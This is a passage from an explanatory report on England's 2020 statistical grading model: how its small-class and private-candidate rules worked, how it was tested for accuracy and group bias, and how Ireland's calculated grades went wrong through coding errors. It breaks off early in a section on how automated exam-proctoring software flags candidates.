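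The thresholds were a compromise over the same problem. Ofqual simulated the rule on 2019 data, assuming that teachers overestimated 30% of students by one grade. Thresholds of 1 and 10 raised the national share of A grades or better by 0.43 percentage points, 5 and 15 raised it by 0.89, and 10 and 20 by 1.51. Ofqual chose 5 and 15. In the same data, H was 15 or less for more than half of A-level school-subject combinations, but these covered only 18.5% of entries. The share of entries was much smaller at GCSE, where classes are larger.

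The exception for small classes mattered most in subjects that few students take. In 2020, the model alone set A-level music grades at only 3% of schools, compared with 71% for mathematics. Independent schools stood to gain most from the exception because small classes are more common there.

Students in larger classes did not receive lower grades to offset the generosity to small classes, although Paulden thought they appeared to have, writing that schools with medium or large classes "took the hit" to keep national results down. Under the binding rules, the boards first set the national cut-scores using marks from the model's predictions, even for small classes, and brought in the teachers' estimates afterwards. The generosity to small classes therefore never entered the national calculation. Ofqual had considered lowering everybody else's grades to compensate, but decided against it because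 that would have marked larger classes more severely than the evidence justified.

The results fit this account. At grade A or above, music results were 17.5 percentage points higher than their national prediction, while mathematics results were only 0.4 points higher. The rule did not lower the grades of students in larger classes, but they were worse off than students in small ones.

### Private candidates, new schools and other exceptions

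A private candidate takes an exam through a school that has not taught them. The school's past results are a poor guide to how that student would do, and teachers who want to protect their own students have a reason to rank an outsider low. Ofqual therefore excluded both 2020 and past private candidates from the calculation, then put the 2020 candidates back into the rank order once everyone else had a grade.

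A private candidate ranked between two students with a C got a C. A candidate ranked between a student with a B and one with a C got the teacher-estimated grade if it was a B or a C, and otherwise whichever of the two was closer to the estimate. A candidate ranked above all the school's own students got the teacher-estimated grade, provided it was at least as high as the top student's grade.

This produces an odd result at the school with no past A*s. If a private candidate and the school's own best student were both estimated an A*, and the private candidate was ranked first, the private candidate would get the A* and the other student an A. Private candidates at recognised distance-learning providers went through the ordinary model, since all the students there are private candidates.

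Schools with no past results in a subject got their teacher-estimated grades unchanged. Ofqual considered giving them the national grade distribution or a history modelled on similar schools. It rejected both because a school that had entered only one student in the past three years would get its teachers' estimates under the small-class rule, and Ofqual thought it indefensible to treat a school with none very differently. About 2% of A-level entries in 2019 came from schools with no past results in the subject.

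GCSEs needed more adjustments because a reform had recently replaced the old A* to G scale with grades 9 to 1. Subjects had one or two years of results on the new scale, depending on when they had switched, except for five small subjects, including Persian and Turkish, which had none. For those five, the exam boards matched the old grades to the new ones at three points (A to 7, C to 4 and G to 1) and used the pattern of the teachers' estimates to fill in the grades between.

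Very large colleges could not sensibly rank every student who was retaking English or mathematics. Those with more than 500 entries put the students they expected to get grades 4 to 1 into groups of ten, and every student in a group got the highest grade the model gave to anyone in that group.

Some GCSE subjects also have two levels of paper, called tiers. The foundation tier normally goes no higher than grade 5, and the higher tier no lower than grade 3. The model ranked all of a school's students together, so a foundation student could get a 6, which the foundation papers do not offer. Ofqual acknowledged that preventing this would better fit its aim of awarding each student's most likely grade. But a student could then have received a higher grade than someone the teachers had ranked above them, and Ofqual gave priority to the rank order.

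### No student's work

Schools looked at students' work. Alec Reed Academy's *Process for awarding GCSEs, AS and A levels summer 2020*, a diagram on the school's website, lists mock exams, classwork, homework and coursework among the evidence behind its estimates and rankings. The boards received only the estimates and ranks, and for entries above the small-class threshold, only the rank of the two affected the result. A rank of second did not show whether a student had narrowly missed first place or been far behind.

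In a normal year, senior examiners check the statistics by reading a sample of scripts near each proposed grade boundary before they settle it, to see whether the work there is as good as it was the year before. In 2020 there were no scripts, so the boards set the cut-scores without this check. They could rerun the calculation if a school had sent the wrong data, but they had no student work to re-mark.

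## Testing accuracy before results are released

The exam boards had no student work to check the calculated grades against, so Ofqual could only test the 2020 grading model on a year when students had sat their exams. Ofqual used the model to predict 2019 A-level grades from the 2016 to 2018 results, then compared each prediction with the grade the student actually got. This was a much better test than checking the national totals, which the model could reproduce even if it gave individual students the wrong grades.

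Ofqual and the exam boards compared eleven candidate models in four A-level and four GCSE subjects. The most accurate models had similar scores. In A-level biology, for example, six of the eleven predicted between 65% and 67% of grades exactly. The model that Ofqual chose was not the most accurate in any of the eight subjects, but it was within about two percentage points of the best in each. Ofqual also considered how evenly the models treated different groups of students and how practical they were to run.

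### What the 2019 test found

The figure Ofqual emphasised was accuracy "within one grade", which counts a prediction as accurate if it is exactly right or one grade out. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions met this standard. That result covers only schools with at least ten students in the subject. An annex gives the rates for schools of every size, and there 41 of the 55 subjects pass 90%. It also gives the share of grades the model got exactly right:

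| A-level subject, 2019 | Students | Exactly right | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 47,044 | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Biology | 63,580 | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| Mathematics | 83,898 | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| Physics | 36,025 | 58.5% | 95.5% |
| Further mathematics | 13,473 | 49.9% | 88.6% |
| French | 7,589 | 49.7% | 91.7% |
| Music | 5,056 | 47.0% | 91.9% |
| German | 2,857 | 42.1% | 87.0% |
| Italian | 799 | 26.7% | 75.0% |

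Across all 55 subjects, weighted by number of students, the model predicted about 61% of grades exactly. It therefore got roughly 285,000 of the 733,000 grades in the test wrong, most of them by one grade.

Ofqual left the smallest schools out of its accuracy test because it could not test the small-class rule, which applied to nearly a fifth of A-level entries. Testing the rule would have required teacher-estimated grades for 2019, which did not exist.

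GCSE accuracy also varied by subject. The model predicted 74.5% of English language grades exactly, but only 39.3% of music grades. In 12 of the 22 subjects tested, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade. Ofqual expected accuracy to improve by perhaps 1.5 percentage points in 2020, because most subjects would have two years of results on the new grading scale instead of one.

### A test with perfect rankings

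The 2020 model depended on teachers' rankings of their students. Teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual used the order of those students' actual exam marks instead. It wrote that "the only limitation" of this was that some students had tied marks.

A much bigger limitation was that the 2019 students were ranked by the same marks that had determined their grades, so the ranking already reflected any panic in the exam or luck with the questions. Almost the only possible error was in predicting how many of each grade a school would receive, and that error accounts for nearly all of the 39% of grades that did not match. In 2020, mistakes in the teachers' rankings would add to it.

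A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the model gives a large school exactly the right number of each grade, and the school's results are spread like the national ones. Suppose the teachers' ranking also correlates with exam marks at 0.8, which is within the range earlier research found for teachers' estimates. If rankings and marks both follow a bell curve, only about four in ten students get the grade they would have got in the exam. Teachers are not to blame for all of the mismatches, since nobody can predict who will have a bad day, but the 61% was still close to a best case.

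In the body of its interim report, Ofqual described the model's accuracy as comparable with a normal year "when assuming that the rank orders submitted by centres are correct". The executive summary makes the same comparison without stating this assumption.

Because Ofqual had no teachers' judgements from 2019, it also could not test the main alternative, which was to award the teacher-estimated grades. It could compare the eleven statistical models only with each other. Teacher-estimated grades replaced the statistical approach on 17 August.

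### Why "within one grade" hides the harm

A student with a university offer of AAB who would have got AAB in the exams could be given ABB instead. All three predictions would be accurate to within one grade, but the student would miss the offer.

The measure is also easy to score well on. In 2019, 67.8% of A-level entries in England received an A, B or C, so predicting a B for every entry would have been correct to within one grade for about 68% of them. The model did far better, but its scores of 90% and above should be compared with that baseline.

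Exact matches are more informative, but they also need converting into results for a student with three A levels. If each grade has a 60% chance of being exactly right and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Ofqual found that the errors were balanced overall, so about half of the wrong grades would be too high and half too low. Each grade would then have about a 20% chance of being too low, and a student would have about a 49% chance of getting at least one grade that was too low.

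Errors are probably not independent. A student who is exceptional for the school may be under-graded in every subject. If errors cluster like this, more than 22% of students receive three correct grades, and students who are under-graded are more likely to be under-graded in two or three subjects.

### The comparison with ordinary marking

Ofqual defended the model by arguing that exam grades are not exact either. Its earlier research had estimated how often students receive the grade that the senior examiner's marking would have given them. Ofqual charted the model's exact-match rates alongside these estimates and found that the two covered a similar range.

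The defence has some force, because people who accept exam grades already accept a good deal of error. But the marking research measured whether examiners agree about work a student has done, while the test of the model measured whether a calculation could reproduce results when it already had the correct ranking of students. The errors also affect different people. In ordinary marking, the students most at risk are those whose work is close to a grade boundary. The model also put the best student at a school with weak results at risk, even if any examiner would have been sure of the grade that student's paper deserved.

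Shortly before results day, Dennis Sherwood warned in *Ofqual's Summer Symposium, Slide 12* that the model might lower as many as 30% of teachers' grades and that the rules for appeals were too narrow. He has long cited inconsistent marking as evidence that students also need a better way to challenge ordinary exam grades. On that view, the finding that the model was about as unreliable as marking is not reassuring and can also count against exams.

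His forecast was, if anything, too low for A levels, where the model lowered the grades for 39.1% of entries. He also cautioned that the share of grades lowered is not an error rate. In reply to a reader, he imagined a school whose two students deserve an A and a B but whose teachers submit an A* and an A. The model lowers both, so it changes 100% of the estimates and gets both grades right.

Ofqual returned to the comparison in December 2020, in *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*. It cited Dhillon's 2005 study of 60,824 A-level results, in which 8.8% were two or more grades away from the teacher's estimate. In 2020 the model lowered only 3.5% of entries by that much, so it produced fewer big surprises than Dhillon found after real exams. Yet the public rejected the model's surprises after accepting those from exams. Ofqual conceded that, in hindsight, this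 was clearly because a disappointing grade normally comes from the student's own work, whereas students in 2020 had no chance to show what they could do.

An automated system that only matches the error rate of the process it replaces may not be accurate enough if people could influence the old process but cannot influence the new one.

### The search for outlier students

Ofqual knew before results day that the model would be unreliable for some outlier students, and it tried to find them. It looked for students whose average GCSE result was more than two standard deviations above their school's average for a subject, or whose teacher-estimated grade stood out by the same margin. It kept only those whose teachers had ranked them first or second and whose calculated grade differed from the teachers' estimate.

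The data included 738,418 A-level entries. The GCSE method flagged 2,485 of them (0.34%) as outliers, and the share rose to 0.36% when Ofqual also compared students with those of earlier years. The method based on teachers' estimates flagged 2,272 (0.31%). Only 701 entries were on both of the 2020 lists, so the methods mostly disagreed about which entries were outliers.

Ofqual described its thresholds as largely arbitrary. The GCSE list shrank from 2,485 entries to 352 when Ofqual also required that nobody else at the school had the same estimate and that the school's estimates were no more generous than average. The GCSE method also excluded all students without a usable GCSE record, who accounted for 125,577 entries. Neither method covered the bottom of the rankings, where a school could have been allotted a U even if it had no weak students that year.

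Ofqual's deeper problem was that it could not tell whether a flagged grade was wrong. It set out four scenarios for a student much stronger than the school's usual intake:

- Teachers estimate an A*, the model gives an A, and the student would have got the A*.
- Teachers estimate an A*, the model gives an A, and the student would have got the A.
- Teachers estimate an A, the model gives an A, and the student would have got the A.
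- Teachers estimate an A, the model gives an A, and the student would have got an A*.

The first two scenarios produce identical data, as do the last two. The search also missed the student in the last scenario because it kept only cases where the model and the teachers disagreed. Switching to the higher of the two grades did not help that student either.

Individual cases were sometimes clearer. One school had 12 students in a subject, and its estimates averaged only a quarter of a grade above the model's, yet its top student went from an estimated A* to a B. Ofqual thought this looked anomalous. At another school, the top student of 37 fell from an estimated A* to a C. The estimates there averaged 1.19 grades above the model's, so Ofqual thought some reduction was justified but could not say how much.

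Ofqual decided not to correct any of these grades automatically. It feared that doing so would change some correct grades and miss some wrong ones, and it concluded that only an appeal, with evidence from the school, could settle whether a grade was right. Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) calls that appeals process essential and notes that it was never used.

The caution about automatic corrections was sensible, but with only about 2,500 entries on the list, the exam boards could have asked the schools for their evidence before results day. This would not have helped the students whom the search missed, but they could still have appealed.

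The 0.3% to 0.4% is the share of students who met a particular description, not an estimate of how many grades were wrong. Even with perfect rankings, the 2019 test suggested that about a hundred times as many grades were wrong.

### Ireland's coding errors

A model can pass an accuracy test and still give students the wrong grades if the program that runs on results day contains a mistake. This happened in Ireland, which moved to calculated grades in May 2020 for the Leaving Certificate, its final secondary school exams.

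The Irish government avoided one of England's problems by removing each school's past results from its model before releasing any grades, as The Journal's *Leaving Cert 2020* (2020) reported. The revised model lowered 17% of teachers' grades and raised 4%. It still adjusted teachers' grades using the students' own earlier exam results, averaged over a class.

Students received their results on 7 September. On 30 September the education minister, Norma Foley, announced that the program contained two errors. According to the Department of Education and Skills' *Statement from the Minister for Education Norma Foley TD and the Department* (2020), the model should have used each class's results in the Junior Cycle exams, taken at about 15, for Irish, English, mathematics and each student's two best other subjects. The program used the two worst instead. It also included a civics subject that it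 should have ignored, with negligible effect, as Foley told the Oireachtas (2020), Ireland's parliament. The department's *Leaving Certificate 2020* (2020) traced the main error to a single line of code written by an outside contractor.

The department then hired Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit that specialises in educational measurement, to check the code. ETS found a third error within days. When a student had not taken one of the three core subjects, the program should have filled the gap with a national average, but it used the student's next best subject instead.

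On 3 October the department raised 6,870 grades for 6,100 students, about one in ten of those who received results. They came from 614 of the 741 schools and other exam centres. Foley told the Oireachtas that 5,408 students went up in one subject, 621 in two and 71 in three or more. The errors had also made some grades too high, and students kept those grades. The Irish Examiner's *Further errors discovered with Leaving Cert code during review* reported that the department had not released the number of students who benefited. By 3 October universities had been making offers based on the wrong results for weeks.

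Testing the formula on past data would not necessarily have caught these errors, because the formula was not at fault. A simple check would probably have worked, in which a second team writes its own program from the written method, without seeing the first one, and compares the results. Confusing the best subjects with the worst would have produced different figures for almost every class, so even a hand calculation for one class should have shown the mistake. ETS reviewed only a sample of the code in the time available, and Foley told the Oireachtas that she had also asked for a comprehensive independent review.

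### Tests Ofqual could have run before August

Ofqual could have tested the rankings indirectly. Exam boards had collected teachers' forecast grades in earlier years, and Ofqual cites research on the forecasts for the OCR board's A levels in 2012 and 2014. Ofqual could have run the model on one of those years, ordering students by forecast instead of exam mark, to estimate how much accuracy the model lost. The estimate would have been rough because many students had the same forecast grade.

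A small trial in May 2020 could have refined Ofqual's accuracy test. Two teachers at each of several dozen schools would have ranked the same students separately. Ofqual could then have shuffled the 2019 rankings until they differed from the exam order by about as much as the two teachers' rankings differed from each other, and run the test again. Two teachers can share the same mistaken view of a student, so the new test would still have overstated the model's accuracy, but by less than the test with a perfect ranking did.

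Ofqual needed to test the model separately on improving schools. In GCSE English language, it found that schools' real results changed more between 2018 and 2019 than the model predicted. Ofqual took this as a sign that the model would not widen gaps between groups of students, but it also means that the model understated both improvements and declines. Ofqual could have selected schools whose results rose from 2016 to 2018 and checked whether the model's 2019 predictions for them were too low. It would have had to select them based on the earlier years, because any model's predictions will look too low for schools chosen for doing surprisingly well in 2019.

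Ofqual could also have used the 2019 data to partly assess how the model treated outlier students. Nobody can know what a flagged student would have got in 2020, but everyone who took A levels in 2019 has a real grade. Ofqual could have found the 2019 students whose GCSE results stood out at their school and counted how often the model put them below the grade they earned. It could also have counted the A*s earned in 2019 at schools that had none in the previous three years. These counts would not have settled individual cases in 2020, but Ofqual could have used them to estimate how many unfair results to expect and how many appeals to prepare for.

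The most useful figure for ministers would have been the number of students who would lose university places because of the model. UCAS knew which offers the 2019 applicants held. Combining those offers with the model's predictions would have shown how many students met their conditions in the exams but would have missed them under the model. In December 2020, Ofqual announced a data-sharing project with UCAS for research on that summer's grades. By then, about 15,000 students had lost first-choice places because of grades that were later raised.

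## Testing the grades for unequal effects on groups of students

An accuracy figure counts every wrong grade equally, whichever student received it. In August 2020, critics complained publicly that the calculated grades had harmed some students more than others, especially those from poorer areas and those at state schools and colleges. Ofqual wrote in its interim report that its analyses showed no evidence of bias. Both sides could cite real figures because the figures measured different things.

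People wanted to know whether the model changed the gaps between groups that appear in any year's exam results, whether it lowered teachers' estimates more for some groups than for others, and whether some students were more likely than others to get the wrong grade. These questions can have different answers, as a made-up example shows. In it, 100 students from poorer areas and 100 from richer areas all take the same A level.

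| Number of students out of 100 | Poorer areas | Richer areas |
|---|---|---|
| Got an A in a typical earlier year | 20 | 30 |
| Teachers estimated an A | 35 | 40 |
| Model gave an A | 20 | 30 |
| Would have earned an A in the exam | 20 | 30 |
| Would have earned an A and got one | 12 | 27 |

The gap between the areas is still ten students, but the model removed 15 estimated As in the poorer areas and only 10 in the richer ones. A student who would have earned an A in an exam had a 60% chance of getting it in a poorer area, compared with 90% in a richer one. The totals are still correct because the model also gave As to eight students in the poorer areas and three in the richer ones who would have missed the grade.

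Checking the gaps in grades between groups requires only earlier years' results for comparison. Checking how far the model lowered each group's grades requires the teachers' estimates. Checking the model's errors requires the grades students would have earned in exams, which nobody has for 2020, so Ofqual could study errors only by running the model on 2019, when students sat exams.

### Prediction errors and the make-up of schools

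Before choosing the model, Ofqual tested it for unequal effects in five GCSE and three A-level subjects. For each school, it compared the share of students the model put at or above certain grades in 2019 with the share who actually achieved those grades. It then ran regressions to estimate how much this error changed with each characteristic of a school while holding the others fixed. The characteristics included the proportions of girls, white students, students with special educational needs, students eligible for free school meals and students from deprived neighbourhoods.

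The effects were very small. In GCSE English language, each extra percentage point in a school's share of girls was associated with an underestimate of 0.08 points in the share of students getting a grade 4 or better. A school lost a full point only if its share of girls was at least 12.5 points above average, as it was in about 8% of schools. The proportion eligible for free school meals had no significant effect. Excluding A-level French, where the sample was too small for reliable results, the strongest effect was in GCSE history. There, ten extra percentage points of white students on free school meals were associated with an overestimate of 1.6 points at grade 4, which favoured the school.

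Ofqual's test couldn't support its claim that the approach was "proven not to differentially advantage or disadvantage" any group. The test compared each school's totals, so a school where the model gave the A to the wrong student still counted as perfectly predicted. It also ranked students by their real exam marks, which left out any prejudice in teachers' rankings, as Ofqual acknowledged later in the same report. And it covered only grades A and C (7 and 4 at GCSE), so it missed any effect confined to the top grade.

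Ofqual also found that its model predicted A-level biology grades less accurately at schools with weaker 2018 results, though accuracy in GCSE English language was roughly level. Ofqual commented that the biology result did not indicate a disadvantage, because the estimates were unbiased, meaning that they were too high about as often as too low. But a school with more errors has more students whose grades are too low, and a student who loses a university place because of a low grade is not helped by another student's high one. Part of the difference may arise because stronger schools' grades bunch near the top of the scale, which makes them easier to predict.

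### The gaps in the 2020 results

The student-level analysis that Ofqual published on results day included the teachers' rankings. It compared the calculated grades with real results from 2018 and 2019 in 30 A-level subjects at 2,547 schools and colleges, about 470,000 entries a year. It left out mathematics, the biggest subject, because students had not sat the current version in all three years. These are the gaps in the share of entries graded A or above, in percentage points:

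| Gap at grade A or above | 2018 | 2019 | 2020, calculated grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least deprived third of areas over most deprived third | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Not eligible for free school meals over eligible | 6.8 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| White students over Black students | 8.4 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| White students over Asian students | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Chinese students over white students | 11.0 | 13.6 | 14.2 |
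| Girls over boys | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| No special educational needs over some | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

Most of these changes are about as large as those between 2018 and 2019, when everybody sat exams. The free school meals gap grew by a point at grade A but hardly changed at grade C, and the gap by neighbourhood shrank at both grades.

Ofqual also checked a concern from earlier research that teachers underestimate strong students from disadvantaged backgrounds. Among the third of students with the best GCSE results, the share of entries graded A or above rose from 44.8% to 48.6% in the most deprived areas and from 52.1% to 55.8% in the least deprived. This is good evidence that the model did not mark down strong students from poorer areas as a group.

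The change for students with special educational needs deserved a closer look than it got. Among those receiving support without a formal statement of their needs, the share of entries graded A or above fell from 23.4% to 22.0%, while for students without such needs it rose from 23.9% to 24.8%. The prior attainment of both groups had barely changed. Ofqual correctly called the drop very small. However, *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) reports that the most consistent bias earlier studies found in teachers' judgements was against students with special educational needs.

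The results for sex are harder to interpret. Girls' lead over boys in A level grades grew in 2020 even though their advantage in prior attainment had shrunk. Once Ofqual allowed for GCSE results and other characteristics, boys usually did slightly better than girls, but the boys' lead narrowed in 2020, as it had in 2019. Because the model fixed how many of each grade a school received, girls could gain on boys within a school mainly through the teachers' rankings. Teachers told Ofqual's researchers that boys are more likely to make a last-minute push before exams, and that this was hard to credit fairly. The change might therefore reflect a small bias towards girls or the continuation of a real trend.

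### Cuts to teachers' estimates by neighbourhood

These comparisons with earlier years do not show which students' estimates the model cut most. After questions about this, Ofqual published *Annex Q* (2020), which sorts students into three groups by how deprived their home area is. The table shows how many percentage points each group lost between the teachers' estimates and the calculated grades.

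| Grade or better | Most deprived third | Middle third | Least deprived third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 4.2 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| A | 10.4 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| B | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.5 |
| C | 10.4 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| D | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| E | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Students from the least deprived areas lost more at A* and A, while those from the most deprived areas lost more from B downwards, so either side could find a row to support its case.

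The answer also depends on how one measures a cut. Teachers put 31.4% of entries from the most deprived areas at A or above, and the model cut this to 21.0%, removing a third of those grades. In the least deprived areas the share fell from 39.7% to 28.3%, a loss of 29%. The most deprived group lost a larger proportion at every grade. This measure is more relevant to a student whose teachers had estimated an A, because it is close to that student's chance of losing the grade.

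A bigger cut is not necessarily a mistake, though. Ofqual cites research in its annex that teachers overestimate disadvantaged students' grades by more, and points out that students with lower grades have more room for overestimation. Under the model, the share of the most deprived group with a C or above rose by 2.0 percentage points from 2019, compared with 0.7 for the least deprived group, even though the model had cut the most deprived group's estimates by more.

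The same thing could happen at a single college. AoC Jobs' *A level predicted grades the Ofqual conundrum* (2020) quotes Andy Forbes, principal of City of Bristol College, as saying that the college's pass rate was 2% higher than in 2019 and that over 60% of the grades it submitted had gone down.

### Independent schools, colleges and small classes

The difference between types of school was much larger than any difference between neighbourhoods. Ofqual's interim report put the rise in A and A* grades at 4.7 percentage points in independent schools and 0.3 points in sixth-form, further education and tertiary colleges combined. Ofqual's more detailed December breakdown, which covers a slightly different set of schools, also shows how often the model lowered a teacher's estimate and how many entries kept the estimate unchanged because the class was small.

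| Type of school | A or above, 2019 | A or above, calculated 2020 | Estimates lowered | Entries in exempt small classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.3% | 48.7% | 33.8% | 8.3% |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Academy | 23.1% | 25.4% | 39.7% | 4.4% |
| Comprehensive | 19.5% | 22.1% | 41.2% | 5.4% |
| Sixth-form college | 21.9% | 22.0% | 39.8% | 0.6% |
| Further education college | 12.3% | 13.7% | 45.6% | 5.9% |

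Independent schools gained the most percentage points, but they started from the highest share of top grades. Comprehensives gained slightly more in proportion, since 2.7 points on 19.5% is a bigger increase than 5.4 on 43.3%. Sixth-form colleges stand out because their share of top grades barely moved. Only 720 of their 119,048 entries were in exempt small classes, compared with 8,242 of 98,966 at independent schools.

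Students in exempt classes benefited considerably. In independent schools, 59.7% of entries in these classes got an A or A*. In sixth-form colleges 45.4% did, about double the colleges' overall rate. Ofqual warned that students in small classes may differ in ability from other students, so the exemption may not explain all of the difference.

Full exemption explains only part of the independent schools' gain. About 47.7% of their entries outside the exempt classes were graded A or above, more than four percentage points higher than in 2019. The rule also gave partial weight to estimates in somewhat larger classes, which probably explains much of the rest. A college teaching 100 students a subject benefited from neither part of the rule, so its grades stayed close to its past results while estimates raised grades at schools with smaller classes.

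The colleges said they had done worse than this. The day before results day, FE Week reported a survey of 81 sixth-form college principals, in which more than a third said the calculated grades bore little or no resemblance to earlier years' performance. The Sixth Form Colleges Association then analysed 65,000 entries in 41 subjects at 38 colleges. It found that grades were 20% lower than similar students had achieved at those colleges in the past, or "12,048 missing grades", and that no subject had results above its three-year average, according to BBC News' *A-level grades 'drop below three-year average', new analysis suggests*. The association's chief executive, Bill Watkin, told Tes that the model had failed many young people, particularly in larger institutions.

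This is hard to reconcile with Ofqual's figures. The 12,048 missing grades are 18.5% of the entries analysed. If that share of all college entries had dropped by a grade, the proportion at A or above would have fallen by about three percentage points, yet it was flat. Some of the discrepancy may come from the comparison, since the association allowed for students' earlier results and used a three-year average, and 2019 was a weak year for colleges. The 38 colleges may also have done worse than the other 70 or so. The figure of a fifth therefore looks too high for the sector, but Ofqual's figures support the complaint that the rule favoured other schools over large colleges.

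### Strong students at schools with weak records

Suppose 20 schools each enter 20 students a year for a subject, and in a typical year one of the 400 students gets an A*. Over the past three years, only three of the schools have had an A*, and each school's 2020 group resembles its earlier ones. At those three schools, one of the 60 past students got an A*, so the model predicts a share of 1.7%. The top-ranked student gets an A* only if the predicted share is at least 2.5%. The model therefore gives no A*s at any of the 20 schools, including the one where a student would have earned one.

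This would barely show in the group figures. The A* rate for the 400 students is 0% when it should be 0.25%, a difference too small for a regression to separate from chance. The national adjustment might have restored the student's A*, but it could equally have kept the national total right by giving an A* to someone at another school. If the 20 schools are in poorer areas, the deprivation gap changes by only a fraction of a percentage point, even though one student has lost an A* and perhaps a university place.

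These errors also run in a predictable direction. The model pulled exceptional students down towards their school's past results and pulled weak students at strong schools up towards them. The errors cancel out on average, but not among students who would have earned an A* at a school that rarely gets one. Ofqual tried to find these students by searching for outliers, but did not break the results down by group.

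Annex Q's figures on A*s are somewhat reassuring. The share of A*s rose from 5.1% to 5.7% in the most deprived areas and from 8.1% to 8.5% in the least deprived, so students from poorer areas did not lose top grades overall. But the figures group students by neighbourhood rather than by school. A student from a deprived area may attend a college with dozens of A*s on its record, while one from a comfortable area may attend a school with none.

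### What the switch to teachers' estimates did to the gaps

In November 2020, Ofqual published the full analysis by Lee, Stringer and Zanini (2020), *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level*. It compared the results of 2018 and 2019 with three sets of 2020 grades: the teachers' estimates, the calculated grades and the final grades awarded after the reversal. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020) gives the main finding, that the calculated grades would have stayed closer than the final grades to the usual relationship between students' backgrounds and their results. The final grades departed from it only slightly, and their main effect was to raise results for every group.

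The exception was at GCSE, where Schools Week (2020) reported that about 6,300 entries from pupils with low prior attainment and no recorded socio-economic status may have been overestimated by more than others. Most of these pupils were at independent schools. The pattern was equally clear in the calculated grades, so the model had not removed it.

In 2021, Stratton and colleagues re-examined the estimates and found that they were about half a grade higher on average than exam results. Grades rose slightly more at schools in the most deprived areas, probably because students with lower grades had more room to move up. They also rose slightly more at independent schools, and somewhat less for A-level students at sixth-form colleges. Apart from prior attainment, the characteristics of students and schools together explained under 1% of the variation in A-level grades. Prior attainment predicted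 the estimates a little better than it had predicted exam results. This may be because teachers ignored the luck of the exam day, or because they relied too heavily on old results and underrated students who had improved.

The gap between school types in top grades grew again after the reversal. In 2019, independent schools were 21.4 percentage points ahead of sixth-form colleges at grade A or above. The gap was 26.7 points under the calculated grades and 28.9 under the final grades. At grade C or above, the gap narrowed because almost all independent school entries already reached that grade. Withdrawing the model restored the grades that teachers had estimated for college students, but left those students further behind independent students in the competition for the most selective courses.

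### Whether "biased" is the right word

Ofqual defined its task narrowly, so that the model should neither reduce nor widen existing inequalities. By that standard, the results were not biased by neighbourhood, ethnicity or eligibility for free school meals. A tougher standard would have required Ofqual to decide how far the 2020 results should depart from normal exam results, which nobody had asked it to do.

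*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on what people mean by algorithmic bias, also locates the problem elsewhere. It accepts that adjusting for the past relationship between a school's teacher grades and its exam results is reasonable where staff and grading habits are stable. It objects to tying the available grades so closely to the school's record when a grade is meant to reflect an individual's achievement. On this account, the model could treat every group equally and still be unfair.

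*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), a paper on AI in education, argues that passing a test of group fairness would not have shown that the model was fair. If earlier results reflect unequal schooling, a model that assigns grades from those results reproduces the inequality. This is a serious point, but it also applies to exams, since the gaps came from exam results. The model went further and imposed those gaps on students who had no chance to do better than their school's past results.

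The term "biased" best fits the small-class rule. The rule gave students at schools with small classes a predictable advantage that was unrelated to their work, and small classes were more common at independent schools. The students had this advantage even though Ofqual had a sound statistical reason for the rule and did not design it to favour anyone.

### Checks to run before results

By June 2020 the exam boards had the real estimates and rankings. They could have run the model with and without the small-class rule and compared the results by school type and class size. Ofqual had already simulated the rule on 2019 data and published the extra top grades by subject. Splitting those results by school type would have shown who benefited. Ministers would then have had two months to decide whether to grade large colleges somewhat more generously too.

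To show the effects on individuals, Ofqual's test on 2019 data also needed to compare how often students who earned an A or A* that year would have kept it under the model, broken down by their school's past results and by their sex, ethnicity and neighbourhood. The last two rows of the made-up example show this kind of comparison. Teachers may also underrate some groups, such as students with special educational needs. To test the effect, Ofqual could have moved these students a place or two down each ranking and counted the grades that changed.

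Combinations of groups are harder to test. Ofqual tested ethnicity together with sex, and ethnicity together with free school meals, but left out three-way combinations because the numbers were too small to be reliable. Even two-way combinations can leave few entries to analyse. About 4% of the A-level entries Ofqual analysed came from Black students and 5% from students on free school meals. If the two were unrelated, about 1,000 entries would be in both groups, or about 34 per subject. Pooling the subjects gives a usable figure, but chance alone could move the share of A grades in a group that size by more than two percentage points either way. For smaller groups, people need to read the individual cases, starting with students who dropped two or more grades.

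Every table should have a separate row for the 16% of A-level entries that Ofqual could not link to background data. The only group whose GCSE entries Ofqual found to be overestimated was pupils of unknown socio-economic status.

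## Reading the output of automated proctoring: what a flag is worth

Ofqual could test its model on data from 2019, when every student had a real exam grade. A university that buys proctoring software has no comparable data, because nobody knows for certain which of its past candidates cheated. Someone must still decide how much weight to give the flags it receives after each exam.

### How the software turns a recording into a score

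The examiner first chooses the settings. Proctorio (2021) described its settings in a letter to six US senators who had asked how proctoring tools work. Some only restrict the candidate's computer, while others record the session or prompt the candidate to turn the camera around the room. The examiner can switch on any combination and change it from one exam to the next.

The identity check comes next. In Proctorio's basic version, the candidate holds up a photo ID and the examiner can compare the pictures later. In Examplify, the ExamSoft product that California used for its bar exam, software makes the first comparison. It reduces the face on the webcam to a list of measurements and calculates their distance from those of an earlier photograph. If the distance is below a threshold, it treats the two faces as the same person. Burgess and colleagues found that Examplify can repeat the comparison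 throughout the exam, depending on the settings.

Face recognition tries to establish whose face is in the picture, while face detection only looks for a face of any kind. Proctorio told the senators that it uses detection, not recognition. If the software finds no face, the candidate may have left the room, and if it finds two, somebody else may have come in. Emotion inference guesses what a person feels, such as nervousness, from the face or voice. EU law bans it in education, with narrow exceptions. Proctorio's list of features for the senators doesn't include it, though a nervous candidate who fidgets can still set off a movement flag.

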